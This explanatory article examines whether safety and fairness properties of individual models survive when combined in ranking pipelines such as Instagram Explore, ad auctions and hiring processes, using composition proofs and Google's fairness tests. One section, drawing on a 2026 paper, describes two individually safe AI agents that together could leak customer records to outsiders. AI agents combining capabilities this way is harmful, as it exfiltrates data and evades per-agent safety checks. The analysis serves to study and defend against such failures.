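# Whether the safety properties of individual models survive in production ranking pipelines

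## How a ranking pipeline works and what it means for safety to survive in it

A ranking pipeline is the chain of models and rules that turns a large pool of items into the short list a person sees. Social media feeds, search engines, job sites and advertising systems all use one. The pool may hold billions of posts, and the pipeline has to choose a few dozen in the moment between a tap and the page appearing. A model accurate enough to choose well is too slow to run on the whole pool. Companies therefore use fast models to discard almost everything, slower models to score what remains, and further rules to remove or reorder items before the page loads.

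Engineers usually train and test each component of the pipeline, whether a model or a rule, separately. One team may show that its click model is equally accurate for men and women, and another that its classifier catches most hate speech. The user's final list may not have those properties, because later components select from, reweight and mix the output of earlier ones. Joining components in this way, called composition, can preserve, weaken or destroy a safety property.

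### From a billion posts to one screen

Explore, Instagram's page of recommended photos and videos, is a convenient example because Meta, which owns Instagram, has described it twice. *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains the models and how Meta trains them. *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, gives current numbers.

When a user opens Explore, the first stage is retrieval, in which several sources nominate candidates. These sources include trending posts, posts similar to ones the user has liked, and a "two-tower" neural network. One tower turns data about the user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and training pushes the two lists close together when the user engaged with the post. Because the towers run separately, Meta can compute the lists for posts in advance and, when a request arrives,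 look up only the posts whose lists are closest to the user's. The separation that makes this fast also prevents the network from using features that describe the user's history with a particular kind of item, which are usually the most informative. Retrieval passes on up to 1,500 items. Later models cannot recover posts that retrieval missed, so *GRank* (2025), a paper on industrial retrieval, treats the quality of the retrieved set as the upper bound on the performance of the whole system.

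A light first-stage ranker then cuts the 1,500 items to 100. It is trained to predict which items the next, heavier ranker would put at the top, so its training target reflects users only indirectly. If the heavier ranker mistakenly ranks some items too high, the lighter one learns to pass those items on.

That second-stage ranker predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions. Meta's 2026 description lists dozens, including liking, saving, resharing, watching more than 95% of a video and clicking "Not Interested". A formula that Meta's engineers call the value model adds the predictions into one number:

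score = w(click) × P(click) + w(like) × P(like) − w(see less) × P(see less) + …

In general terms, a ranking score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of each action, and the weights are called serving weights. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by LinkedIn researchers, lists Microsoft, Pinterest, Snapchat and Spotify among the companies that have stated or suggested that they use some variant of this design. xAI's *X algorithm*, the code for the feed of the social network X, also contains such a sum.

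A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a like 4 and a "see less" −10. Post A has predicted probabilities of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.02 for these actions, so it scores 0.20 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.08. Post B, with 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, scores 0.12 and ranks first. If the weight on "see less" is changed to −2, post A scores 0.24 and post B 0.20, so post A ranks first. The models themselves have not changed, so tests of them would give the same results as before.

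The sum also assumes that the models are calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) measures calibration as the predicted click rate divided by the observed one, so a perfect predictor scores 1. If a model predicts twice as many likes for videos as they get, the effect on the ranking is the same as doubling the weight on likes for videos alone. A model that overpredicts for one kind of post and underpredicts for another can still have an overall ratio of 1, because the errors can cancel out in the average.

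In a simplified view of the pipeline, platforms apply content policy after scoring. In Explore's final reranking stage, Meta may remove or lower items based on "integrity" scores, which concern harmful or rule-breaking content, and may spread out posts by the same author. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer et al., 2020) describes the usual arrangement, drawing on the experience of Facebook's AI group. Classifiers inspect content as people upload it. The platform removes a post immediately only if the classifier is very confident, and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. While they decide, it may demote the post, ranking it lower so that fewer people see it. Platforms also demote material that their rules allow but that they consider poor, such as clickbait.

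When one stage of a pipeline removes a post, later stages cannot bring it back. Demotion only lowers the post's score, so its effect depends on the scores of the other posts. If a post scores three times as high as the next one, halving its score still leaves it in first place.

Platforms apply content policy at several points in the pipeline. *Integrity and Junkiness Failure Handling for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2023) reports that Facebook's search engine deletes the worst material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, from the index that retrieval searches, and demotes borderline items in the ranking layers. Explore applies a rule earlier, dropping objectionable or much-reported posts from a user's history before using that history to look for similar ones. A filter may also cover only part of the pool. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026)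 reports on two randomised trials at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In one, which began in November 2023, the company hid from the test group's newsfeed any content that a Google classifier scored at 0.70 or more for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company scored only content by members who had set their language to English, so the filter did not cover content by other members.

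### Who owns which stage

Different people usually look after these stages, though the public evidence is mostly passing remarks. Hsu and colleagues note that retrieval may belong to a separate engineering team, which tunes it for recall on a single outcome such as clicks, meaning the share of the items a user would have clicked that it fetches. Meta describes product teams at Instagram that kept their own separate records, if any, of which models they had in production. A domain expert such as a product manager chooses which actions to predict, according to Hsu and colleagues, and staff typically set the serving weights by trial and error or by automated search in live experiments. The best evidence that separate teams handle demotion comes from the organisers' short biographies in *Integrity 2022* (2022), a proposal for a research workshop. The organisers include Facebook managers who led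 dedicated News Feed Integrity groups.

Research papers from industry also describe this separation. *RecFlow* (2024), which presents a dataset covering every stage of a commercial video recommender, says that engineers work only on their assigned stage and that few people study how the stages interact. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) says that teams conventionally design, train and serve the stages independently, and *UniRec* (2026) adds that existing systems give each stage its own local objective. Both of these 2026 papers propose ways to join the stages, so they may overstate the separation. Still, their descriptions match what Meta and the LinkedIn researchers write about their own companies.

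### The ad auction

Ads reach the same screen by another route. Whenever a slot opens, the platform holds an auction among the ads that target this user. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives Meta's formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. The bid times that probability is roughly what the platform can expect to earn by showing the ad once. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page for developers, calls the combination of bid and probability an "effective bid". The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and image are.

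Suppose one advertiser bids $20 for a sale that the model predicts with 1% probability, and another bids $5 for a sale predicted with 5% probability. If their quality scores are equal, the second ad wins because its expected value is 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for the first. The predicted probability therefore affects the result as much as the bid does, and a different model would send the same two ads to different people. Advertisers cannot see these values, all of which Meta's machine learning controls, including the bid that enters the formula.

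The pipeline then combines posts and ads into a final list, converting their scores into positions. People look at the top of a list far more than further down, so position affects exposure, the share of user attention that an item or group of items receives through its positions. If first place draws 40% of the attention and second place 20%, a job candidate ranked first with a score of 0.51 gets twice the exposure of one ranked second with 0.50. A scoring bias too small for most tests to detect can determine which candidate comes first.

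### Properties of a part and properties of the whole

A component-level property is what a test shows to be true of one component alone. It can sound almost the same as a system-level property, which is true of what users finally get.

On a job site, the component-level fairness property might be that a click model is equally well calibrated for women and men. The system-level property is that women and men receive equally useful recommendations, which also depends on which jobs retrieval fetched and whether the serving weights suit both groups. For banned content, the component-level claim might be that a classifier catches 95% of rule-breaking posts in a test set, while the system-level claim concerns how often users see such posts. A language model's developer might show that the model refuses when a user asks it directly for instructions to make a weapon. The product built around the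 model may also contain a search component that pastes web pages into the model's input and an advertising component that adds its own text. The system-level property is that the whole product does not show anyone those instructions.

Evidence about one of these properties does not transfer to another. Accuracy is also a separate property, and it is easy to mistake for safety. Meta counts an Instagram model as "stable" only when all its predictions stay within a healthy range for calibration and for how well they separate action from inaction. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but a model can pass it by correctly predicting that many people will click on a post that breaks the rules.

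Combining components into a pipeline can affect a property in three ways. It may preserve the property. Deletion from the index is the clearest case. If every item that reaches the screen comes from a pool with no banned items, the pipeline can't show a banned item, however the ranker scores the pool. Fairly strong quality guarantees can also survive under some conditions. Hsu and colleagues prove that a pipeline with well-calibrated models serves each user the best available item if its weights are proportional to the user's true preferences and retrieval gives every relevant item some chance of selection. They assume much stricter calibration than an average ratio of 1, since it has to hold across the entire range of users and items.

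The property may also carry over with a calculable loss. Another theorem by Hsu and colleagues concerns two sets of users: those in one group, and those of a kind found in both groups. If the best item that retrieval fetches is better on average for the first set by more than ε, then the gap in what users finally get is at least ε times the smallest preference weight, even if the downstream models and weights are perfect. Measuring the gap at retrieval therefore gives a minimum for the final gap.

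The remaining possibility is that the property does not carry over. In that case, the component passes its test, but we cannot infer from the result how the whole pipeline will behave.

### A filter that works and a feed that does not improve

Some system-level properties have no component-level version. One is prevalence, Meta's main published measure of harmful content, which is the percentage of content views that are of rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company estimates prevalence by labelling the content in a sample of views, so a post's chance of being sampled is proportional to how often it is viewed. Prevalence can't be measured for a classifier alone because a classifier has no viewers. Facebook gives four reasons why people see harmful content: detection came too late, review took time, the company reviewed the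 item and wrongly left it up, or nobody detected or reported it. Only the last closely resembles the error measured on a classifier's test set.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 (1%) break the rules. A filter removes 95% of those and nothing else. That leaves 500 bad posts among 990,500, or 0.05%, and the team that built the filter can truthfully report a twentyfold improvement. Suppose a ranker that has learned what people click on is then 20 times as likely to select one of the remaining bad posts as a clean one. The 500 bad posts carry as much weight in the selection as 10,000 clean ones would, against 990,000 clean posts. Bad posts therefore make up 1% of what users see, the same share as before filtering.

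A ratio of 20 exactly cancels a filter that catches 95% of bad posts. A filter that catches 90% is cancelled by a ratio of only 10, and one that catches 99% by a ratio of 100. None of these figures is an estimate for a real platform. The ratio can also be below 1 if demotion or a heavy weight on "see less" pushes bad posts down the ranking. With a ratio of one half, prevalence in the example would be about 0.025%, half what the filter alone would leave.

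The filter still helped, because without it the same ranker would have filled about 17% of the feed with bad posts. It divided the odds of meeting a bad post by 20 both before and after ranking, so its relative effect survived in full, although the absolute figure of 0.05% did not. This assumes that the ranker boosts the posts the filter missed no more than it would have boosted the ones it caught. If the ranker instead treats the 9,500 caught posts like clean ones and boosts only the 500 missed ones, the feed without the filter would have contained 1.9% bad posts, and the filter would have cut prevalence only by about half despite catching 95% of bad posts.

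Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) includes both kinds of measure. Enforcement precision on Facebook, which measures how rarely Meta mistakenly acts against content, averaged around 91% at the end of the first half of 2026. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Precision could not have shown this rise because it covers only content Meta acted on. However, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits this fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, so by its account a better component does sometimes produce a better feed.

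Prevalence figures also depend on how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work, which altered their labelling. Users also react to what they see, and the models then learn from those reactions. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* attributes the difficulty of building a safe recommender largely to this feedback loop, which a test on a fixed set of posts leaves out.

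To calculate the share of bad posts in the feed from the filter's test result, an engineer also needs to know how strongly the ranker favours the posts that the filter misses. Neither a test of the filter alone nor a test of the ranker on ordinary posts measures this. Tests of fairness and of a language model's refusals leave out similar numbers, though these are harder to write down. When does a test of one component predict the behaviour of the whole pipeline?

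## Proofs that fair or safe parts can make an unfair or unsafe whole

A component's test result guarantees nothing about the whole pipeline without assumptions about the other components. Computer scientists have proved this for fairness by constructing small systems in which every component passes a strict test but the whole system fails it. A 2026 paper does something similar for safety. The constructions are simple enough to follow by hand, and each depends on a fact about the other components that a test of a single component doesn't cover.

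### Individual fairness

Most of the proofs use a definition called individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed in 2011. It requires that similar people get similar chances. Similarity depends on the task, since two people can be equally qualified for a job and differ widely in their interest in buying a sofa. Each task therefore has its own distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v. It runs from 0, for people who are alike in everything that matters to the task, to 1. A classifier may make random choices, so it accepts person u with some probability p(u). For yes-or-no decisions, the classifier is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

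|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

The chances of two people at a distance of 0.1 may differ by up to ten percentage points, and two people at a distance of 0 must have the same chance. With more than two possible outcomes, the left side becomes the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two people's probabilities for any set of outcomes.

Individual fairness is demanding because it covers every pair, whereas group fairness compares only averages, such as the acceptance rates of equally qualified men and women. But somebody has to supply the distance D, which Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call the main practical barrier to using the definition. Their proofs assume that the right distance is known.

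### Two fair advertisers and one slot

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for the job ad is 0. Ana is much more likely than Ben to buy household goods, and their distance for the household-goods ad is 0.5. A job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.7 and for Ben with probability 0.2. Both advertisers satisfy the inequality.

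Now the two advertisers compete for a single slot on each person's screen, and the household advertiser always bids more. Ana and Ben see the job ad only when the household advertiser stays out and the job advertiser bids:

Ana: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Their chances of seeing the job ad are 40 percentage points apart, although the definition permits no gap. The job advertiser treats them identically, so the gap comes entirely from the household advertiser, whose legitimate interest in Ana leads it to take slots where she would otherwise have seen the job ad.

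Giving the job ad priority would fix this case, but no tie-breaking rule works in every case. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks whose distances are not all 0 or 1, and any tie-breaking rule, including a random one, there are two classifiers that are each fair alone but unfair when they compete.

They also give a mechanism that always works. The platform picks an advertiser by lottery, without looking at the user, and then runs that advertiser's classifier. With an even lottery, Ana and Ben each see the job ad with probability 0.4. However, more slots stay empty. Ana's is empty 25% of the time and Ben's 50%, compared with 6% and 16% when the household advertiser had priority, so a platform that earns money from each ad has a reason to dislike this mechanism.

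### Parts that look unfair and make a fair whole

The job advertiser could also close the gap on its own. The household advertiser leaves 30% of Ana's slots free and 80% of Ben's. If the job advertiser keeps bidding for Ana with probability 0.8 but cuts its probability for Ben to 0.3, each sees the job ad with probability 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8 for Ana and 0.8 × 0.3 for Ben). The outcome is fair, but an auditor who tested the job advertiser alone would find that it treats two equally qualified people very differently.

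Dwork and Ilvento prove that this correction works in general, provided that everyone has some chance of reaching the second classifier and that this classifier alone controls the outcome. Their example is a school where students must commit to the football team before they can try out for the orchestra. But the correction lowers everyone's chance to that of the person who is hardest to reach, so Ben's falls from 0.64 to 0.24 and Ana gains nothing. It also depends on the other advertiser's behaviour. If the household advertiser leaves the market, the job advertiser's bids of 0.8 and 0.3 produce an unfair result.

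A component test can therefore mislead in both directions, and so can a test for group fairness. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a household advertiser bids aggressively for new mothers. The job advertiser notices that its ad reaches too few women and raises its bids for women in general. It then wins more slots for other women, but the richer household advertiser still outbids it for new mothers. Men and women now see the job ad at equal rates, so it passes a test for equality between the sexes, even though new mothers still don't see it. The job advertiser may be unable to detect this, since the law may forbid it to collect data on parental status.

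### Combining decisions with OR and AND

Components also combine without competing. An item enters Instagram's candidate pool if at least one retrieval source returns it (an OR), and it reaches the screen only if it passes every later filter (an AND).

Dwork and Ilvento work out the simplest case, in which two identical and independent classifiers judge the same people for the same task. If each accepts u with probability p(u) and v with probability p(v), the gap changes as follows:

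gap after OR = original gap × (2 − p(u) − p(v))

gap after AND = original gap × (p(u) + p(v))

OR therefore widens the gap when the two probabilities add up to less than 1, and AND widens it when they add up to more.

| Chances under one classifier | Gap | Gap after OR of two | Gap after AND of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

If the original gap was the largest that D permits, any widening breaks the inequality. Adding more classifiers does not always widen the gap. For two applicants whose chances at each college are 0.5 and 0.1, the gap in their chances of at least one acceptance exceeds the original 0.4 with two to eight colleges. With nine, it falls below 0.4 because both applicants are likely to get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that if a fair system accepts everyone with probability at least one half,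 adding another fair classifier that does the same keeps the OR fair. Retrieval falls far short of this condition because it accepts a tiny fraction of the pool.

AND causes a different problem when the components have different purposes. For example, a university might admit ten equally able students, two who can pay the fees and eight who need help. The financial aid office has limited money, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability, say one half. Each office treated the ten students alike, yet the two with money can attend for certain, while each of the others can attend only with probability one half. Neither office measured fairness by who can attend, which is the outcome that matters.

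### When people drop out between stages

In all these examples, each decision about a person is made without regard to who else is under consideration, but a post's position in a ranking depends on the other candidates that retrieval fetched. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies this kind of dependence in a two-stage process in which a company hires a team and later scores or promotes its members.

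Requiring hiring to be individually fair, and the second stage to be individually fair within whichever team it sees, gives almost no protection, even in a pipeline with only two stages. Suppose a company divides all candidates into two possible teams and tosses a coin to decide which one to hire, so everyone has the same chance of a job. Afterwards it promotes every member of the first team, or nobody if it hired the second. Within each team it treats everyone alike. Yet two candidates on different teams can be identical in every relevant respect, and one is sure of promotion if hired while the other is sure to be passed over. The definition limits how differently two candidates may be treated according to the distance between them. Here that distance is 0, so the unfairness exceeds any multiple of what the definition permits.

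Unfairness can also arise when people are grouped less arbitrarily, such as in teams. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five under a rule that gives the most qualified members the best chance of promotion that fairness within the team allows. Alice, with a qualification of 0.8, has an equally qualified teammate and a 35% chance of promotion. Frank also has 0.8 but stands out in a weaker team, so his chance is 57%. George, at 0.6, has a better chance than Bob, at 0.7 (36% against 25%), again because of their teammates.

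Well-intentioned team assignments can put a whole group at a disadvantage. A company that has had trouble keeping minority employees might place its most talented minority hires together, for mutual support, and spread its other talented hires one to a team. If it then promotes the best person in each team, the minority hires compete with one another and fewer of them advance. Spreading them out avoids this, but if the company pays equal bonuses based on the team's average performance, talented minority hires get smaller bonuses because they are now in weaker teams.

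An auditor who checks each stage separately will miss this unfairness. The hiring stage passes because people's chances of selection are equal, and the second stage passes because people within each team are treated fairly. Neither test compares similar people who ended up in different teams. Checking that the teams have the same average quality does not help either. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious company that puts each minority member in a team with a slightly more talented majority member. The teams' averages can match perfectly while minority members almost never come first.

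Testing the entire process as a unit would catch such unfairness. The authors object that this gives the designers of each stage little guidance and locks the stages together, so that a change to the bonus policy would mean evaluating everything again. Their alternative is to make the first stage depend on a limited description of the second, in three steps:

1. The owners of the second stage state a policy, which is an upper limit on how differently any scoring rule they might adopt could treat one person in one team and another person in another team.
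2. The designers of the first stage use these limits to group the possible teams. For any two people, the teams in one group are those in which the policy guarantees them similar scores.
3. The first stage must then give similar people similar chances of landing in each group, as well as similar chances of selection overall.

If the first stage meets these conditions, then under every scoring rule the policy permits, two people's final score distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of their distance D. (The measure of difference treats scores of 0.70 and 0.71 as nearly the same, which total variation distance does not.) The owners of the second stage can later switch to another permitted rule, for example because market conditions have changed. The guarantee does not cover rules chosen in response to who is on the team, such as a switch to equal bonuses because the company dislikes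 the person who would have received the largest one.

How hard this guarantee is to provide depends on the second stage's policy. If the second stage scores each person without regard to the rest of the team, ordinary fair selection in the first stage is enough. If swapping one member for a similar one never changes the scores much, several known selection methods work. For some policies, no first stage can provide the guarantee. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to extend the results from scores to rankings. This is hard because a strict cutoff separates nearly equal candidates and so violates individual fairness even within a single stage.

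### Two safe agents and a forbidden capability

The fairness proofs concern people's chances, but Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, asks whether a system can do a forbidden thing at all. The paper studies AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by combining models and tools. Each agent starts with some capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities make others available. An agent is safe if applying the rules until they add nothing new never produces a forbidden capability.

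The proof needs three capabilities, a, b and f, and a rule that a and b together give f, which is forbidden. An agent with only a is safe because it cannot use the rule, and so is an agent with only b. Together, the two agents have both capabilities and can reach f. Hypothetically, one agent might be able to read a company's customer records and another to email outsiders, so they could leak the records only by working together.

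The result depends on a rule that requires two prerequisites together. If every rule had only one prerequisite, anything the pair could reach, one of them could already reach alone. Models of a system that record only links between pairs of capabilities therefore cannot represent this failure, unless someone adds an artificial node for "a and b".

Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and says its mathematical novelty is not the contribution. He acknowledges that logicians and computer scientists knew of the same effect in older formalisms, and that security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless privileges. He considers the simplicity a strength because it shows that better design of the individual components cannot remove the problem.

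That argument is sound, but the three-capability example contradicts another of the paper's theorems, which states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. Adding b to an agent with no capabilities yields one new capability, while adding it to an agent that already has a yields two, b and f. The main theorem does not rely on the faulty one, but the paper's guarantee for a step-by-step method of acquiring capabilities does.

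As a remedy, Spera proposes working out in advance the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. A group of agents is then unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of those combinations. This tests the group as a whole, and it works only if the list of rules is complete.

### Guarantees that do survive composition

Composition is not hopeless for every property. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about confidential data, limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person. A computation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's entry and any set Z of outputs,

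Pr[M(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ Z]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If separate teams run computations with ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the same data, the combination has an ε of at most 0.6, even if the teams don't coordinate. No single entry can change the probability of any combined output by a factor of more than e^0.6, or about 1.8. Anyone can process the published output further without weakening the guarantee.

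Fairness comes close to this when independent classifiers make decisions for the same task. The formulas for OR and AND show that two such classifiers can at most double a gap, and Dwork and colleagues describe such losses as growing gracefully. The comparison fails when tasks compete, because Ana and Ben's permitted gap for the job ad was 0, and no multiple of 0 covers a gap of 0.40. Dwork and Ilvento considered giving competing classifiers a shared fairness budget, by analogy with privacy. That budget would have to stay within the smaller of the two distances, so the household advertiser would have to treat Ana and Ben alike just because they are equally qualified for a job.

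Later decisions remain fair if they depend solely on the label that a fair classifier assigned. A ranking pipeline does not usually meet this condition, because later models evaluate the user and the item again using their own features.

Content safety doesn't even start with a limit that holds in every case. The privacy inequality covers every database and every output, so later components can't defeat it by concentrating on exceptions. But the claim that a filter catches 95% of banned posts is an average over a test set, and a ranker can concentrate on the 5% that the filter misses.

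Engineers can also preserve properties without needing losses to add up, by using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees and what it needs from its surroundings to do so. Whoever assembles the system checks that every component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others. Spera traces this approach to work from 1983 and calls it the closest relative of his own. He notes that it checks a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, whereas he wants to know everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. His example still shows why the assumptions matter, because the first agent is safe only if no partner has b, and a contract would have stated that condition explicitly.

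In a contract for content safety, the filter team might promise to remove 95% of banned posts and no others, assuming that at most 1% of incoming posts are banned. The ranking team might promise that its ranker is at most twice as likely to select a banned post that the filter missed as to select a clean one. Together these promises would limit banned posts to about 0.1% of what users see. The second promise is the difficult one, because the ranking team would have to measure its ranker on posts that the filter missed, which human reviewers would first have to find by sampling. The team would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the ranker changed.

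The policy that Dwork and colleagues pass from the second stage to the first is a contract of this sort for fairness. Dwork and Ilvento similarly propose classifiers that come with a description of the inputs they expect and of what will happen to their outputs. They point out that providing these descriptions may conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy. The job advertiser could correct its bids for Ana and Ben only because it knew how often a competitor bid for each of them.

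### How far the proofs reach

The theorems show that for any two tasks of the kind described, some pair of fair classifiers becomes unfair in competition. Whoever writes the proof can choose that pair, so the result doesn't establish whether the classifiers a company actually uses would become unfair. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that fair classifiers stay fair when they compete, but they leave open how common or how large the failures are.

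The formulas for OR and AND also assume that the classifiers' random outputs are independent. Two models trained on the same data may agree much more often than independent models would. If they always agree, combining them with OR or AND gives the same result as using one of them, so the gap does not change.

Dwork and Ilvento did run a small simulation to see how large the violations might be. They generated groups of 100 students, each with a random suitability for a seminar and, independently, for a free pizza lunch at the same hour. They computed a fair classifier for each event and then let the two compete for the students:

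| Who wins when both events want a student | Pairs treated unfairly for pizza | Pairs treated unfairly for the seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar always | 23.0% | none |
| Pizza always | none | 19.8% |
| Coin toss | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Pizza, with a probability equal to the student's suitability for it | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The average excess over the permitted gap was between 0.03 and 0.07, but the worst pair in a group typically exceeded it by 0.1 to 0.4. These figures suggest that the theorem does not depend on unusual cases. They are not estimates for any platform, because the students are hypothetical and the classifiers treat people as differently as the fairness limit allows.

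Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 multi-step tasks from two public collections of AI tool use included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure measures how often the kind of rule the theorem requires occurs, not how often such a rule leads to harm. The theorem has little bearing on content policies that judge each post by itself, because a list of permitted posts cannot contain a banned one. It matters more where harmless pieces combine into something harmful, as they can when a language model works with other tools.

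Only measurements of working systems can show how often composition fails in practice. Researchers have measured skewed delivery in real ad auctions, where advertisers compete much as they do for Ana and Ben. A team at Google has identified conditions under which fair ranking components do make a fair system.

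## Google's test of fairness fixes in a live recommender

In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) tested whether fairness fixes to single components carry over to the output of a large production recommender at Google. The system's final ranking depended on three models, and the researchers made each one fairer without adjusting it to the others. Together, the three fixes removed about 85% of the measured unfairness in the final ranking. This is the strongest published evidence for component-level fairness work, although the test covered only the ranking stage.

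### Four books

Wang and colleagues begin with a case where fairness does not carry over. A bookshop ranks books by expected rating, which it calculates by multiplying the probability that a user clicks on a book by the rating that the user would then give it. One model predicts clicks and another predicts ratings:

| Author of book | Click model | Rating model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
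| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Each model alone ranks a non-white author first, white authors second and third, and a non-white author last. If the top two places receive the same exposure and the bottom two receive the same lower exposure, each model gives the two groups equal exposure. Ranking by the product of the models' scores puts both white authors in the top two places.

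This happens because each book's two scores add up to 0.5, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The white authors' books have middling scores on both, while the others score high on one and low on the other. Testing either model alone can't detect this, because the effect depends on how the two scores are paired in each book.

### Two measures of a fair ranking

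The exposure gap builds on Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. In most of Wang and colleagues' calculations, an item at position r receives exposure of 1/r^0.65, so second place gets 64% as much as first and tenth place 22%. Adding up each group's exposure gives

exposure gap = |exposure of A − exposure of B| / (exposure of A + exposure of B)

The gap is 0 when both groups get equal attention and approaches 1 when one group gets nearly all of it. It doesn't account for how relevant the items are, and a target of 0 makes sense only for groups of equal size. The bookshop example depends on the simpler two-level version of exposure. With the formula above, each model alone favours the non-white authors (a gap of 0.11), and the product favours the white authors (a gap of 0.29).

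The pairwise accuracy gap does take account of what users want. It comes from an earlier Google study, *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). For a small share of requests, Google picked two of the retrieved items at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. When the user clicked on one, the researchers checked whether the ranker had scored it above the other. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the ranker scored the clicked item higher, and random guessing would get 50%. To find the gap, the researchers took pairs with one item from each of two groups and compared the accuracy when the user clicked on group A's item with the accuracy when the user clicked on group B's. A large gap means that the ranker tends to rank one group's items too low even when users want them.

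Good calibration does not prevent this, as Beutel and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose users click on 5% of group A's items and 4% of group B's, and a model predicts the group's average for every item. The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it ranks every A item above every B item. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% when the user wanted the A item and 0% when the user wanted the B item.

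### When fairness carries over

For their main theorem, Wang and colleagues again use two levels of exposure, one for the top half of the list and one for the bottom half. A component is then fair if the two groups have the same median score, because half of each group lands in the top half. Multiplying scores produces the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so the theorem concerns sums of log scores.

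The median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose three items in group A have log scores of 0, 0 and 3 from one component and 0, 3 and 0 from the other. Both medians are 0, but the sums are 0, 3 and 3, with a median of 3. If every item in group B has a log score of 0 from both components, the groups have equal medians on each component but different medians on the final score.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and in a symmetric distribution the median equals the average. The theorem therefore requires each group's log scores to be symmetrically distributed, both for each component and for the sum of the two. Under those conditions, two fair components make a fair ranking. Engineers can check symmetry by reflecting the scores around their average and testing whether the distribution changes.

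The four books are consistent with this. Any two numbers are symmetric around their midpoint, but on the log scale the groups' medians differ, corresponding to scores of 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.245 for the white authors, so neither model would count as fair under the theorem.

A second theorem, for pairwise accuracy, is much less useful. As printed, it requires the final ranking's accuracy to equal the sum of the two components' accuracies. That sum exceeds 100% if both components do better than guessing, so no useful pair can satisfy the condition. The intuition is still sound, because if two components always agree about which of two items is better, their product agrees too, and the final ranking is exactly as fair as they are.

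### Testing a fix before building it

Since the theory makes the answer depend on the data, Wang and colleagues propose a cheap way to find out for a particular system, which they call counterfactual testing. It estimates what would happen if a team succeeded in making its component fair, without retraining anything:

1. Take a set of items with known groups, along with the scores that every component gave them, and measure the gap in the final ranking.
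2. Choose one component and sort its scores within each group. Give the highest-scoring item in group B the score of the highest-scoring item in group A, give the second-highest the second-highest score, and so on. The two groups now have identical distributions of scores on this component, and the order within each group is unchanged.
3. Multiply these "fixed" scores by the other components' original scores, rank the items again and measure the new gap.
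4. Repeat for every component, and then for several or all of them together.

The results show which single fix would help most and how much unfairness would remain if every team succeeded. They can also reveal a fix that would increase unfairness, which can happen when two components are biased in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data, with 1,000 items in each group. The first component gave group A an average score of 10 and group B an average of 9, and the second gave them 5 and 4. The two components' scores were independent in one dataset. In the other, group B items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other.

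| Component fixed | Exposure gap, independent scores | Exposure gap, anti-correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| First | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.04, now in favour of B | 0.25 |

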